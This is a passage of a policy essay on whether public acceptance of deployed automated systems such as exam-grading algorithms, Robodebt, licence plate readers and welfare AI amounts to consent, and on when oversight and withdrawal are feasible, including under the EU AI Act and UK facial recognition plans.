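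Toronto could provide a better test. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 residents were willing to let Waymo test cars with a human driver, but a majority opposed driverless rides. If the service launches, a pollster could ask the same question a year later in Toronto and in another Canadian city.

### Does familiarity with AI make people accept it?

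People often cite older American surveys as evidence that public acceptance of AI ratchets after deployment. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 the same questions, with answers on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

| Average support | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
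| Autonomous cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

In 2020, people who used AI more and knew more about it were more supportive of autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, though not of weapons. The difference between low and high familiarity was 6% to 10%, and it came mostly from using AI rather than knowing how it works. Support for autonomous vehicles differed more by use of ride-hailing apps. It was 42% among people who had never used one before the pandemic and more than 60% among those who had. Horowitz and colleagues think that people who already let a stranger drive them find it easier to let a machine do it.

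These are differences between people at one moment. Someone who likes new technology will probably use more of it and support more of it, so the surveys can't show that using AI changed anyone's mind. Over the two years, support fell slightly for surgery and for both military uses, and the small rise for vehicles wasn't statistically significant. Few respondents can have encountered any of these systems by 2020, so the surveys also don't test the effect of deployment.

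More recent British results suggest the same. By late 2024, 40% of people in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were barely available to the public when the previous survey began. Yet concern rose about all six other uses of AI that the institute asked about in both surveys. It should have fallen if using AI made people comfortable with AI in general.

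### Two systems that governments gave up

England's exam grading algorithm, a statistical formula, and Australia's Robodebt, which did little more than division, were crude by present standards. But both produced official decisions about individuals without a person approving each one, and few public bodies today admit to using AI that way. Governments abandoned both systems.

England cancelled its school exams in the summer of 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the exam regulator Ofqual replaced the predictions with grades from an algorithm. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from the school's results in the previous three years, and assigned them in order of rank. An outstanding student at a school with a poor record could therefore miss a top grade even if the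 teacher had predicted one. Very small classes kept their teachers' more generous predictions, which tended to help private schools.

Students in England received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students saw the harm the same morning, because they could compare their grade with their school's expectations and with a university offer they had just lost. They protested outside the education department. Scotland had dropped a similar system on 11 August, which gave the government a precedent for backing down. On 17 August the government dropped England's system too and let students have their teachers' predicted grade wherever it was higher. When exams were cancelled again in 2021 because of the pandemic, the education secretary said the government would trust teachers "rather than algorithms".

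Robodebt lasted far longer. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits by comparing the income they had declared with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year, so the system spread the year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months and correctly declared no income, would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. People who couldn't disprove the result could end up with a debt, and disproving it often meant finding payslips several years old.

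Recipients noticed within months of the expansion and began collecting their stories online. The ombudsman and a Senate committee both criticised the scheme in 2017, but the government kept it and won the 2019 election. A court case stopped Robodebt. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts without other evidence of what a person had earned. It promised refunds the following year, and in 2023 a royal commission condemned the whole scheme.

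No polls seem to have tracked support for either system from before its launch until after its end, so nobody can say how far support fell. But Robodebt lasted hundreds of times longer than the exam algorithm, even though it did more lasting harm. The exam algorithm hurt many families on the same morning, while the news was covering it, and they could prove it. Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, and each recipient had reason to wonder whether the mistake was their own.

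### How a benefits model differs from a camera

Drivers in Stockholm knew about the road charge from the first day, and most explanations for rising support depend on that knowledge. Fewer than one in five Britons know that AI helps to assess benefit claims, so a lack of protest is weak evidence that they accept it, as it was for American licence plate readers before 2026. An agency could learn whether people accept the system by telling claimants whenever software has had a part in a decision, though this would also give them a reason to object.

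National polls are also poor at detecting harm to a minority. Robodebt wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people, or about 2% of Australian adults. If all of them had switched from supporting the scheme to opposing it, national support would have dropped by about two points, which is within an ordinary poll's margin of error. A poll of 1,000 adults would have included about 20 of them, too few to measure their views reliably.

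The people most likely to face such a system may also be the least willing to accept it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 71% of Black respondents were concerned about AI in welfare decisions, 12 percentage points more than the public as a whole. People on low incomes were less likely to think the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and digital skills. Most of Stockholm's frequent payers eventually accepted the charge, but it was small and published, and a family is less likely to get used to wrongly losing its benefits.

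Software can also change after people have accepted it. When Stockholm raised its price, the new amount was public and support fell. A benefits agency could lower the score at which its software flags a claim, or switch to a new supplier's model, and the only difference claimants would see is that more of them have to send in documents. Support might hold anyway, as it did for Northern Ireland's speed cameras after the authorities lowered the speed that triggered a fine. But a poll taken before the change is evidence only about the old system, and a journalist who uncovers the change can present it as something officials hid. Driverless cars change too, but a recall at least produces a public record. According to Mass Transit, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in 2026 after one of them drove onto a flooded road.

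The benefits are also harder to see in public services. A passenger can tell whether a driverless taxi arrived safely, but a claimant who is paid correctly can't tell whether AI prevented a mistake. Most of the gain from checking food assistance goes to state budgets. Judging by Stockholm, though, whether people can see the system probably matters more for public opinion than whether they can see what it achieves.

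### Which findings to rely on

The earlier evidence is most useful for AI that people can see working, and least useful where AI does its work inside an office.

| Finding from older technologies | Does it apply to AI that decides or acts? |
|---|---|
| Support can grow once people have lived with a system | Probably for driverless taxis. Nothing shows it yet for AI in benefits, health or immigration |
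| Questions about keeping a system get kinder answers than questions about introducing one | Almost certainly, because this comes from how people answer surveys |
| People who see no benefit can still come to accept a system | Only if they know about it |
| A higher price or a new purpose costs support | Yes, if the public finds out |
| News of misuse can turn opinion within months | Very likely, and faster where many people suffer at once |

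To find out more, an agency would have to start surveying before launch and ask the same question of the general public and the people whose cases the system will handle. It should also ask whether they know the system exists, and report separately the answers of those who do. It would need to survey similar places without the system too. If support is near 50%, reliably detecting a five-point effect takes about 3,100 people per round in places with the system and as many in places without it, or about 12,500 interviews for one round before launch and one after. That is expensive, but affordable for a programme that handles millions of claims.

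Opinion data alone wouldn't have exposed Robodebt, so the agency should publish some facts about the system next to its polls:

- how often staff overrule the software, and how long they spend on each case
- how many refusals or debts appeals overturn, by income and ethnic group
- the date of every change to the model or its thresholds, so that a shift in opinion or in errors can be matched to it

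Food assistance in the United States would be a good place to try this. States are adopting the software at different times, so researchers could survey recipients in states that are about to switch it on and in neighbouring states that aren't. They would have to begin soon, because they can't collect a baseline in a state once it is using the software.

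## Does acceptance after the fact count as consent?

Later acceptance can be a good reason to keep a system, but it isn't consent to the system's introduction. Acceptance counts for little if people believe that nobody will ever remove the system or if they don't know what it does.

Suppose a city installs licence plate readers that most residents oppose, and two years later a poll finds a majority in favour. The police department might argue like this:

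1. Most residents now support the cameras.
2. They have lived with the cameras, so they know what they are supporting.
3. Their opinion today is therefore better than the one they held before.
4. People who support a system consent to it.
5. If the majority consents, the system is legitimate for everyone.

Acceptance after the fact can fall short of consent in two ways. A majority for keeping cameras may include people who would have opposed installing them. In the American survey, most people opposed licence plate readers, but about six in ten would continue existing programmes. People also learn little about cameras by living near them. A driver can pass a reader every day for two years without learning which police forces search its records.

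### Why the later opinion might be the better one

Before a launch, people can only guess what a system will be like. Many Stockholmers expected crowded trains and traffic jams that never came, and an opinion based on a forecast deserves less weight once the forecast proves wrong. The social theorist Jon Elster argues in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes* that someone who has experienced both alternatives should count for more than someone who knows only one.

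The earlier opposition may also be partly due to the status quo effect. People tend to favor the current arrangement, which before launch was a city without cameras. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose between six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the unreliable group, 58.3% chose what they already had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. Some customers may have had good reasons, such as having already bought a generator. But a survey of either group alone would have seemed to show clearly how much customers value reliability.

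A critic who dismisses support for the cameras as habit therefore has to discount the earlier opposition too. But the later poll is better only to the extent that people learned something between the two polls.

### Preferences that adapt to what people can't change

People may instead have given up. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Elster asks why people's wants should settle what is just when those wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice". He calls such wants adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only preferences matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he says he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. A resident who assumes that the cameras are permanent might likewise decide that driving around unrecorded was never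 worth much.

Elster's main sign that a preference is only an adaptation to circumstances is that it reverses when the circumstances do. Suppose a farm worker moves to the city and comes to prefer it. If he moves back to the countryside, he will still prefer the city if he had learned what life there is like, but not if he had only got used to it. Elster admits that the sign isn't conclusive, because addictions are also hard to reverse. The equivalent for a camera network would be to switch it off for six months and then ask people whether they want it back. Stockholm came close to this when it voted on its congestion charge while the charge was suspended. The result suggests that support there was more than resignation, though the suspension had been short.

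He also tentatively offers a condition that a freely formed change of preference should meet. Someone who strictly preferred a city without cameras when both options were possible should not come to strictly prefer one with cameras just because the other is no longer on offer, though they may become indifferent. By this standard, a former opponent who now says "I don't mind" may have made peace with the cameras, whereas one who has become keen on them without learning anything new has probably adapted to having no alternative. In a poll, the keen answer would look like better evidence of acceptance.

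Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation is bad for autonomy but says Elster never properly explains why. Colburn argues that the explanation for an adaptive preference is necessarily hidden from the person who has it, so she hasn't decided on it for herself. On this account, a resident who thinks "the council won't budge, so I'll stop worrying" has made a decision, but one who has found the cameras reassuring ever since they became permanent, without realizing that their permanence is the reason, has not. In the experiments where opinions of a policy improved within days of it taking effect, people probably wouldn't have given the start date as their reason.

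Many Stockholmers seem to have forgotten within a year that they had become more favorable to the charge. People who don't remember objecting can't have weighed their old objections and rejected them. Their present opinion may still be sound, but an agency can't describe it as the result of reconsideration.

People can also keep an adaptive preference after examining it. If a city tells residents how the police have used the records, and that the cameras could still be removed, some will want to keep the cameras anyway. Others may become less content than they were. Elster wouldn't consider that a reason to withhold the information. He argues that the Industrial Revolution may have raised people's hopes and so left them more frustrated, and that some loss of contentment can be worth it if people's wants become more their own.

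### Does staying put count as agreement?

A department with no poll to cite might instead point out that residents still drive past the cameras and hardly anyone has moved away. John Locke argued in 1689 that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by using its territory, even if they only travel on its highways.

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that people can give implied consent only where they believe the matter depends on their choice. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages isn't free to leave his country. To say that the peasant consents by staying, in Hume's view, is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he doesn't leap into the ocean.

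For many people, giving up driving would mean giving up a job. Benefit claimants have even less choice. Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* that public bodies are the only providers of some services, so a claimant who dislikes the software can't apply elsewhere.

Hume also imagines a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years without hearing a complaint, until the old prince returns and the people welcome him with joy. They lived quietly under both rulers. If that counted as consent, they would have consented equally to both, so we can't tell from it which one they wanted. Drivers would likewise use the same roads whether the police deleted plate records after a day or kept them for ever, so we can't tell from their driving which policy they want.

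He does recognise a better form of tacit consent, that of a foreigner who knows a country's laws before settling there. A driver who reads the price on a sign and enters a charging zone anyway, with a decent bus service available, is in roughly that position, unlike one who doesn't know that a camera is there.

Hume described a similar pattern in politics. New rulers usually start out unpopular, he wrote, but time "accustoms the nation" to treat as lawful a family it once saw as usurpers. He thought consent was the best foundation for government where it exists, but that it hardly ever does. In his view, people still owe such rulers obedience because society couldn't survive without government.

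A police department could likewise stop claiming consent and defend its cameras as useful. It would then need evidence that the cameras work, and a favourable poll isn't evidence of that. Society's general need for government doesn't justify any particular camera either.

### What a majority can agree to for other people

Residents who know about the cameras and could vote them out can reasonably accept risks to themselves, but it is harder to see how they could accept risks on someone else's behalf. Most people will never be stopped by police because of a misread plate, just as most Australians never received a Robodebt letter.

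Averages can hide this kind of division even when the cost is only money. After Bergen changed its toll prices, overall support didn't rise, but *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* reports that support tended to be higher in the boroughs where delays had fallen more. Judging by local media, much of the opposition came from outer boroughs, where residents said they paid much of the cost and got little of the public transport that the tolls helped to fund.

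Majorities often bind minorities. People who vote against a tax still have to pay it. But that is because a lawful process produced the tax and gave them a chance to oppose it, and they keep rights that the majority can't simply override. A driver who loses a vote on cameras may have to put up with them. If he is then wrongly stopped, it would still be false to tell him that he had agreed to the risk because his neighbours had.

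### Four kinds of agreement

Agencies and their critics use "consent" for several different things, and a poll can show only some of them.

| | What it means | Can a poll show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | People go along with the system without resisting | Not directly. Compliance and a lack of complaints are better signs |
| Acceptance | People would rather keep the system than remove it | Yes, with a retention question |
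| Informed approval | People support the system knowing what it does, how it fails and what the alternatives are | Only if the poll also tests what they know |
| Authorisation by vote | Voters or their representatives, with the power to refuse, decide to have the system | No. A poll can only try to predict the vote |

People can happily accept a decision that was never left to them. Hume makes this point about the revolution of 1688, saying that most of England's people willingly went along with the change of monarch, though a majority of about seven hundred men had made the decision for nearly ten million.

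A vote authorises a system only if officials would respect a "no". Gothenburg kept its congestion charge after voters rejected it, so the referendum wouldn't have authorised the charge even if they had approved it. In Stockholm, by contrast, politicians promised to abide by the result of their referendum.

Informed approval takes more work to measure. Schmager and colleagues showed 20 people in Norway an interactive prototype of an AI-based welfare service and interviewed them. They were generally positive, partly because they trusted the government and partly because a human would stay involved. The study comes closer to measuring informed approval than most polls do, but its sample is too small to represent the country, and none of the participants had had a claim refused by the system.

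The British government's 2013 Surveillance Camera Code for England and Wales mixes two standards of consent. It counts overt surveillance in public places as "surveillance by consent" wherever the surveillance has a legitimate aim and meets a pressing need, and neither condition requires anyone to agree. Yet the same paragraph also requires the community's consent to be informed "and not assumed by a system operator". This is a much stricter standard, which a rise in poll support wouldn't meet.

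The government modelled the phrase "surveillance by consent" on "policing by consent", which refers to cooperation from the public as a whole, and no individual can withdraw from it. Privacy International's *The manufacture of 'surveillance by consent'* objects that there is very little actual consent in either idea. The group thinks real consent would require meaningful debate and a public that understands the harm cameras do. Supporters of cameras would want the public to hear about the benefits too, which is also a reason to inform people before claiming their consent.

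### How the reversal test works

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The status quo effect also includes extra support that people have good reasons for.

The test starts with a proposal to change some quantity. If people think the change would make things worse, ask them about a change in the opposite direction. If they think that would be worse as well, they are claiming that

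W(q − d) < W(q) and W(q + d) < W(q)

where q is the present amount, d is a modest change and W is how good the overall results are. In other words, they think the present amount is better than any nearby alternative. Most quantities can take many values and few of those values are peaks of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if the world had happened to settle on one. People who hold this view therefore owe an explanation, and if they have none, there is reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence. Many people who think this would have bad results would also oppose lowering intelligence, which implies that it is about right already.

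Sometimes there is a good reason to keep an existing arrangement. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American measures, but switching might do the United States more harm than good. A change may also be too risky if the likely losses are larger than the likely gains.

The double reversal test takes account of these costs and risks. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent treatment can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent that. Their willingness to end up with higher intelligence is a strong reason to think that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

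### Applying the test to a camera network

Suppose a city has 200 licence plate readers, and 60% of residents tell a pollster that they want to keep them. The city could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a quantity that can go up or down. "Keep or remove" won't do, so the city uses the number of cameras.
2. Ask residents whether 150 cameras would be better or worse than 200, then ask the same about 250. Anyone who would prefer one of these isn't simply attached to the present number.
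3. Ask the people who think both would be worse why 200 is right. They might answer that every main road into the city has a camera, so fewer would leave gaps and more would add little. If 200 is just the number that a grant paid for, and nobody has a better reason, the status quo effect probably explains some of their support.
4. Count the costs of switching. Cancelling the contract might trigger a fee, but the city would pay it once, whereas the harms and benefits of the cameras continue every year.
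5. Use the double test for complete removal, because the simple test gives a less definite answer about large changes.

The double test can be applied to how much of a car's movements the police can reconstruct. If new cars started broadcasting a signal that made them easier to track, should the city take down its cameras to keep tracking at its present level? Residents who say yes are then asked whether the city should put the cameras back if the cars later stop broadcasting. Those who say no have given a reason to remove the cameras today, because they would be content with less tracking. Those who would reinstall the cameras support the present level of tracking even when it is no longer the default.

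Some people may say no just because it means doing nothing. The city can check for this by reversing the story. Suppose private security cameras that the police rely on disappear, the city adds plate readers to compensate, and the private cameras later return. The question is then whether the city should take the extra readers down. Someone who would leave things alone in both stories ends up with less tracking in one and more in the other, even though they first called both changes bad. They probably favor whatever is already in place.

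A simpler version, modelled on Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, would fit in an ordinary survey. A city could ask one random group whether to keep its cameras, and ask another whether an imaginary city starting from scratch should have them. Both groups would get the same facts about crime, errors and cost. The difference between the two groups' answers would be an estimate of the status quo effect.

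The test can't determine how many cameras the city should have, because it only shifts the burden of proof. It also can't supply missing facts, such as how many crimes would have gone unsolved. And Bostrom and Ord apply it only to consequences. A resident who thinks that police have no right to record people they don't suspect objects to the recording itself, so asking whether 150 or 250 cameras would be better than 200 doesn't address the objection.

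### When later approval carries weight

Even the best later approval supports only continuing to use the system. If a neighbour borrows your car without asking and you later say you don't mind, you have forgiven him, but he didn't have permission when he took it. If later approval counted as permission, an agency that expected the public to approve eventually would have no reason to ask first.

Public approval is a better reason to keep a system when people know what the system does. For a camera network, that means knowing at least what it records, who can search the records and how often it makes mistakes. A pollster could ask a few factual questions and report separately the answers of people who got them right. In a poll on AI in British welfare, most respondents would lack this knowledge, since most people haven't heard that AI is used there.

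Removal also has to be a realistic option, and people have to know that it is. Elster argues that if someone wants a thing and knows they are free to do without it, a lack of alternatives can't have shaped the want, though other dubious influences still might have. Polls will probably be less favourable when people have a real choice, because people tend to resent a restriction more when they think they could still stop it. Some of that resentment is a distortion too, but support that lasts only as long as people feel powerless is a poor basis for claiming that they agree.

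The people most affected should be consulted separately, because a citywide sample will include too few of them to affect the result. The Home Office's *Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), a draft revision of the British code, links the required privacy assessment to consultation with those most likely to be affected. They need not be given a veto, since few people would let speeding drivers decide whether to keep speed cameras, even though those drivers are the most affected. Objections deserve more weight when they come from people whom the system has wrongly accused, or who have done nothing to attract its attention.

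Finally, approval applies only to the system that people were judging. Residents who accept cameras for finding stolen cars haven't accepted them for immigration enforcement. A poll about software also no longer shows approval once the agency changes the model or its thresholds. The Home Office draft code calls for consultation before officials decide on any new purpose, and its duties cover the continued use of existing cameras as well as the use of new ones. Breaking the code doesn't in itself make an authority liable, but courts may take the breach into account.

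## Can a deployed system be withdrawn, and when must oversight come?

Governments do withdraw deployed systems, but withdrawal gets harder the longer a system runs, so the most important safeguards have to come before launch. David Collingridge described this problem, which researchers call Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change it cheaply but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

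Opinion data show that the public's readiness to demand removal also changes over time. Opposition to road charges peaked shortly before launch, when stopping them was easy but nobody had seen them work, and it faded within months. Opposition to licence plate readers surged after thousands of police agencies had them. By then there was plenty of evidence of misuse, but the records had already spread. Neither peak came when officials had both good evidence and an easy way to withdraw the system. A government that reviews a system only when people protest will tend to review it too early or too late, which is a reason to set review dates in advance.

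### What makes withdrawal hard

England dropped its exam algorithm within days, and Ontario's speed cameras stopped within weeks of the government's announcement. Both withdrawals were quick because little depended on the systems. Every English student already had a teacher's predicted grade to fall back on, and a road still works without a camera. A benefits agency whose software has replaced its caseworkers is in a much worse position, for several reasons:

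- The contract may run for years and charge the agency for leaving early. The supplier may also hold the case records in a format that other software can't read.
- Caseworkers who used to decide claims leave or forget the rules, and the agency stops training new ones.
- Other offices build on the system's output. If a housing department uses the agency's risk scores, it needs a substitute before the agency can stop producing them.
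- Once other agencies have copied the data, deleting the original doesn't remove the copies.
- Officials who bought the system defend it, and they usually control the records that would show whether it works. Australia's government kept Robodebt going for two years after official criticism.

The contract is the easiest of these to handle, because the agency can negotiate a right to leave before it signs. But ending a contract may change little, as when Denver dropped one supplier of plate readers and hired another. Data sharing is the hardest to undo, so an agency that may want to withdraw should share as little as possible during the first years.

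Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, explain the loss of skills with principal-agent theory, which describes what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) that it can't fully supervise. Here the agent is the AI system and the principal is the government, or ultimately the public. The principal may be unable to understand the system's decisions, challenge them or take the task back. Wuttke and colleagues call the last problem dependency.

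Dependency grows in steps. An agency automates a routine task because the software is faster. It then needs fewer experienced staff and loses the people who could do the work by hand or notice when the software is wrong. Taking the task back gets harder each year, until the agency can't do it, even if the software performs badly or voters want it gone. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because good early results encourage wider use and hide the risk.

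Their experiment tests how people react to that prospect, not how often it comes true. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom who read short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail. In some descriptions officials did the work, in some AI did it with clear benefits, and the rest added a warning to the benefits. Average trust in the government was 3.21 with officials and 3.71 with beneficial AI. People's sense of losing control, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.14 with officials, about a third of a point higher with beneficial AI, and 5.43 when the description warned about dependency. With that warning, trust was also lower than it was with officials.

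Warnings about opaque decisions and decisions that nobody could challenge had almost the same effects, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. No group read about the risks of leaving the work to officials, which would have been a fairer comparison. Still, approval of a fast new service could clearly shrink once people learn that the agency can't do without it. Showing people that the agency can switch off the software might reassure them, though the experiment didn't test that.

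### San Francisco's limits on police technology

Restrictions on surveillance can also be reversed. San Francisco banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and about two dozen other American cities followed, according to a WIRED report reposted by HITB. Another 2019 rule required police to get approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before using new surveillance technology.

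On 5 March 2024, 60% of voters approved Proposition E, which loosened that rule. The police can now use a new technology "for at least one year" before the board may disapprove it (San Francisco City Attorney, *Implementation of Proposition E*, 2024). The old rule required the board to act before the police could start using a technology, but now they can keep using it unless the board acts to stop them. By the time the board can object, officers have had a year to come to rely on the tool.

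Sources seem to conflict on whether the facial recognition ban survived. Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E* describes a "yes" vote as support for installing facial recognition cameras without approval from the board or the police commission. But a lawyer for the ACLU of Northern California, which opposed the measure, told WIRED that the ban remained. Both could be right if the police may install a camera capable of facial recognition but may not use that capability.

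The vote shows that a city can weaken its controls on surveillance within five years of adopting them, but it isn't good evidence that San Franciscans had become more accepting of surveillance. The measure also covered car chases, reports on the use of force and a cap on officers' paperwork, so people could vote for it without caring about cameras. The board had passed the 2019 rules without a referendum, so there is no earlier vote to compare it with.

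The San Francisco Board of Supervisors then removed another control. In 2022 it had let the police use live footage and recordings from privately owned cameras under an ordinance with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed. In September 2024 the board removed that end date by passing the *Ordinance rescinding the sunset provision of Ordinance No. 205-22* (2024). The new ordinance also "deemed authorized" any use since 6 February 2024 that had followed the department's policy. An end date gives officers little reason to stop if they can expect retroactive approval.

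Proposition E is harder to change than the rules it replaced. Changing it requires a supermajority until 1 January 2027, according to *Police Department Policies and Procedures*, a summary for voters.

### When oversight comes, and how well it has worked

San Francisco used to require approval before the police bought a technology. Officers had to explain why they needed it and submit a detailed policy for its use, the public could comment, and the board then voted (Daily Journal, *How Proposition E reduces oversight of the San Francisco Police Department*). Approval at this stage avoids every barrier to withdrawal, since there is no contract to break and no data to recall. But the board has to judge the technology when the least is known about it, relying mostly on information from the department that wants it. The approval may also be a poor guide to how officers will use the technology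 three years later.

A time-limited trial followed by a binding vote lets people judge a system from experience. Stockholm did this with its road charge, which it switched off before the vote, and the result settled the argument. The method depends on politicians following the result, and Gothenburg's politicians kept their road charge after losing the vote. Many pilots don't include a vote. Residents of Croydon, in south London, never voted on a pilot of fixed live facial recognition cameras there, which ministers cited in support of the technology. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Overall crime in Croydon was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but without figures from a similar area, nobody can say how much the cameras contributed.

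Trials are also too short to reveal rare harms. If software makes 3,000 decisions without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of decisions). At that rate, an agency that decides 200,000 claims a year would make 200 serious errors.

Congress has long used sunset clauses in surveillance law. It gave 16 of the powers in the Patriot Act an end date of December 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004. In 2015 an approaching deadline helped reformers end the bulk collection of phone records. In March 2020 the two houses failed to agree on an extension and all three powers lapsed, although investigators could still use them in existing cases. A 2008 law lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without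 a warrant, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years.

Renewal is therefore the usual outcome, but the deadlines let reformers attach limits to a bill that the agencies needed, because the power would lapse if legislators did nothing. However, the vote comes after years of use, when officials can warn of what will happen if the power suddenly ends. Unsure legislators can always pass another short extension.

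A change to a system, such as new software or a new purpose, can also trigger a review. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, systems already in service when the rules begin to apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

This trigger is too new to have a track record, but it has two obvious problems. A supplier can avoid the rules by leaving an outdated design unchanged, and a system may be put to a new use without any change in design, as when American plate readers came to be used for immigration enforcement.

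Continuous audit doesn't depend on anyone declaring a change. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, independently oversees police use of cameras in England and Wales. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) reports that practice differed between forces in the live facial recognition deployments he had observed. An approval given years earlier could not have produced that finding. But he can't order a force to stop, and he wants his successor body to have powers of audit, inspection and compliance. Audits also fail if nobody reviews the records, as with the search logs of American plate readers.

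### What the law requires as of December 2026

European law is strictest about live facial recognition, which the AI Act treats as a form of real-time remote biometric identification. The Act has banned police from using it in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a member state may let police use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

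A police force can use an exception only if a national law permits it. It must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency it can start without approval but must ask for it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before officers act on it. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage after the event, which the Act treats as a high-risk use.

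High-risk uses also include AI that helps decide who gets public benefits. *Article 27*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a public body to assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to update the assessment if it considers that the facts have changed. These and the other main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

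The delay happened because the technical standards that suppliers are supposed to follow were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Enforcing the duties on time would have left suppliers to guess what counted as compliance.

But the delay also lets more systems enter service before the rules apply. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply if they were already in service when the duties began. If one copy of a model was in service by then, later copies also get the grace period, provided the design stays the same. A benefits agency that launches in January 2027 could therefore run its software for more than three and a half years before it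 had to comply fully. Data protection law applies in the meantime, but an assessment that the Act normally requires before first use would happen after the agency had reorganised its work around the system.

Britain is legislating on police facial recognition after deploying it. The government consulted on a legal framework between December 2025 and February 2026, and published its plans on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Police would have to show that each use was proportionate and based on intelligence, and independent testers would check the technology for bias. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. Meanwhile, the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

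On 17 November the bill had not yet reached Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Scotland, by contrast, intends to settle whether police use of facial recognition is lawful before it begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

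| Rule | When it applies | Before or after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions | Since February 2025 | Before, and again before each use |
| EU duties for new high-risk public systems | From 2 December 2027 | Before |
| The same duties for public systems already in service | By 2 August 2030 | After |
| Britain's planned facial recognition law | No date yet | After, since police already use the technology |

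### Would early vetoes block systems that people come to value?

Binding public votes before deployment would block some systems. A vote in 2005 would almost certainly have stopped Stockholm's road charge, which most residents later supported. A refusal can also last, as South Euclid's ban on automated tickets has.

A city that refuses a system can still buy a later version, as San Francisco's voters showed when they loosened their rules, but a city that deploys one can't recall records that other agencies have copied. Refusing also does harm that nobody can undo, such as when a crime stays unsolved or a claimant waits months for money. Whether to refuse or to run a trial depends largely on how likely officials are to remove a system that turns out badly.

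A simple calculation, with made-up values, makes this clearer. Suppose a good system is worth one point a year and a bad one costs one point a year. The system would normally run for ten years, and a one-year trial reveals which kind it is. If p is the chance that it is good and r is the chance that officials would really remove a bad one, then

value of a trial = 10p − (1 − p)(10 − 9r)

Refusing the system has a value of zero. If the system has an even chance of being good, a trial is better than refusal whenever there is any chance of removal. If it has only a 30% chance of being good, a trial is better only if the chance of removal is above about 63%. A city that can reliably remove systems can therefore reasonably try systems that are less likely to be good. However, the calculation overstates the value of trials because it assumes that the harm stops when the system is removed.

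For road charges, a trial with a real end date is usually better than a veto. The case for an early veto is stronger for a surveillance network that shares its records from the first day, because removing the network can't undo the sharing and there is no good evidence that people come to value such networks.

### A timetable for a benefits agency

Suppose an agency wants autonomous AI to approve or refuse claims in a region that receives 4,000 a week. The numbers below are illustrative, but the order of the steps matters.

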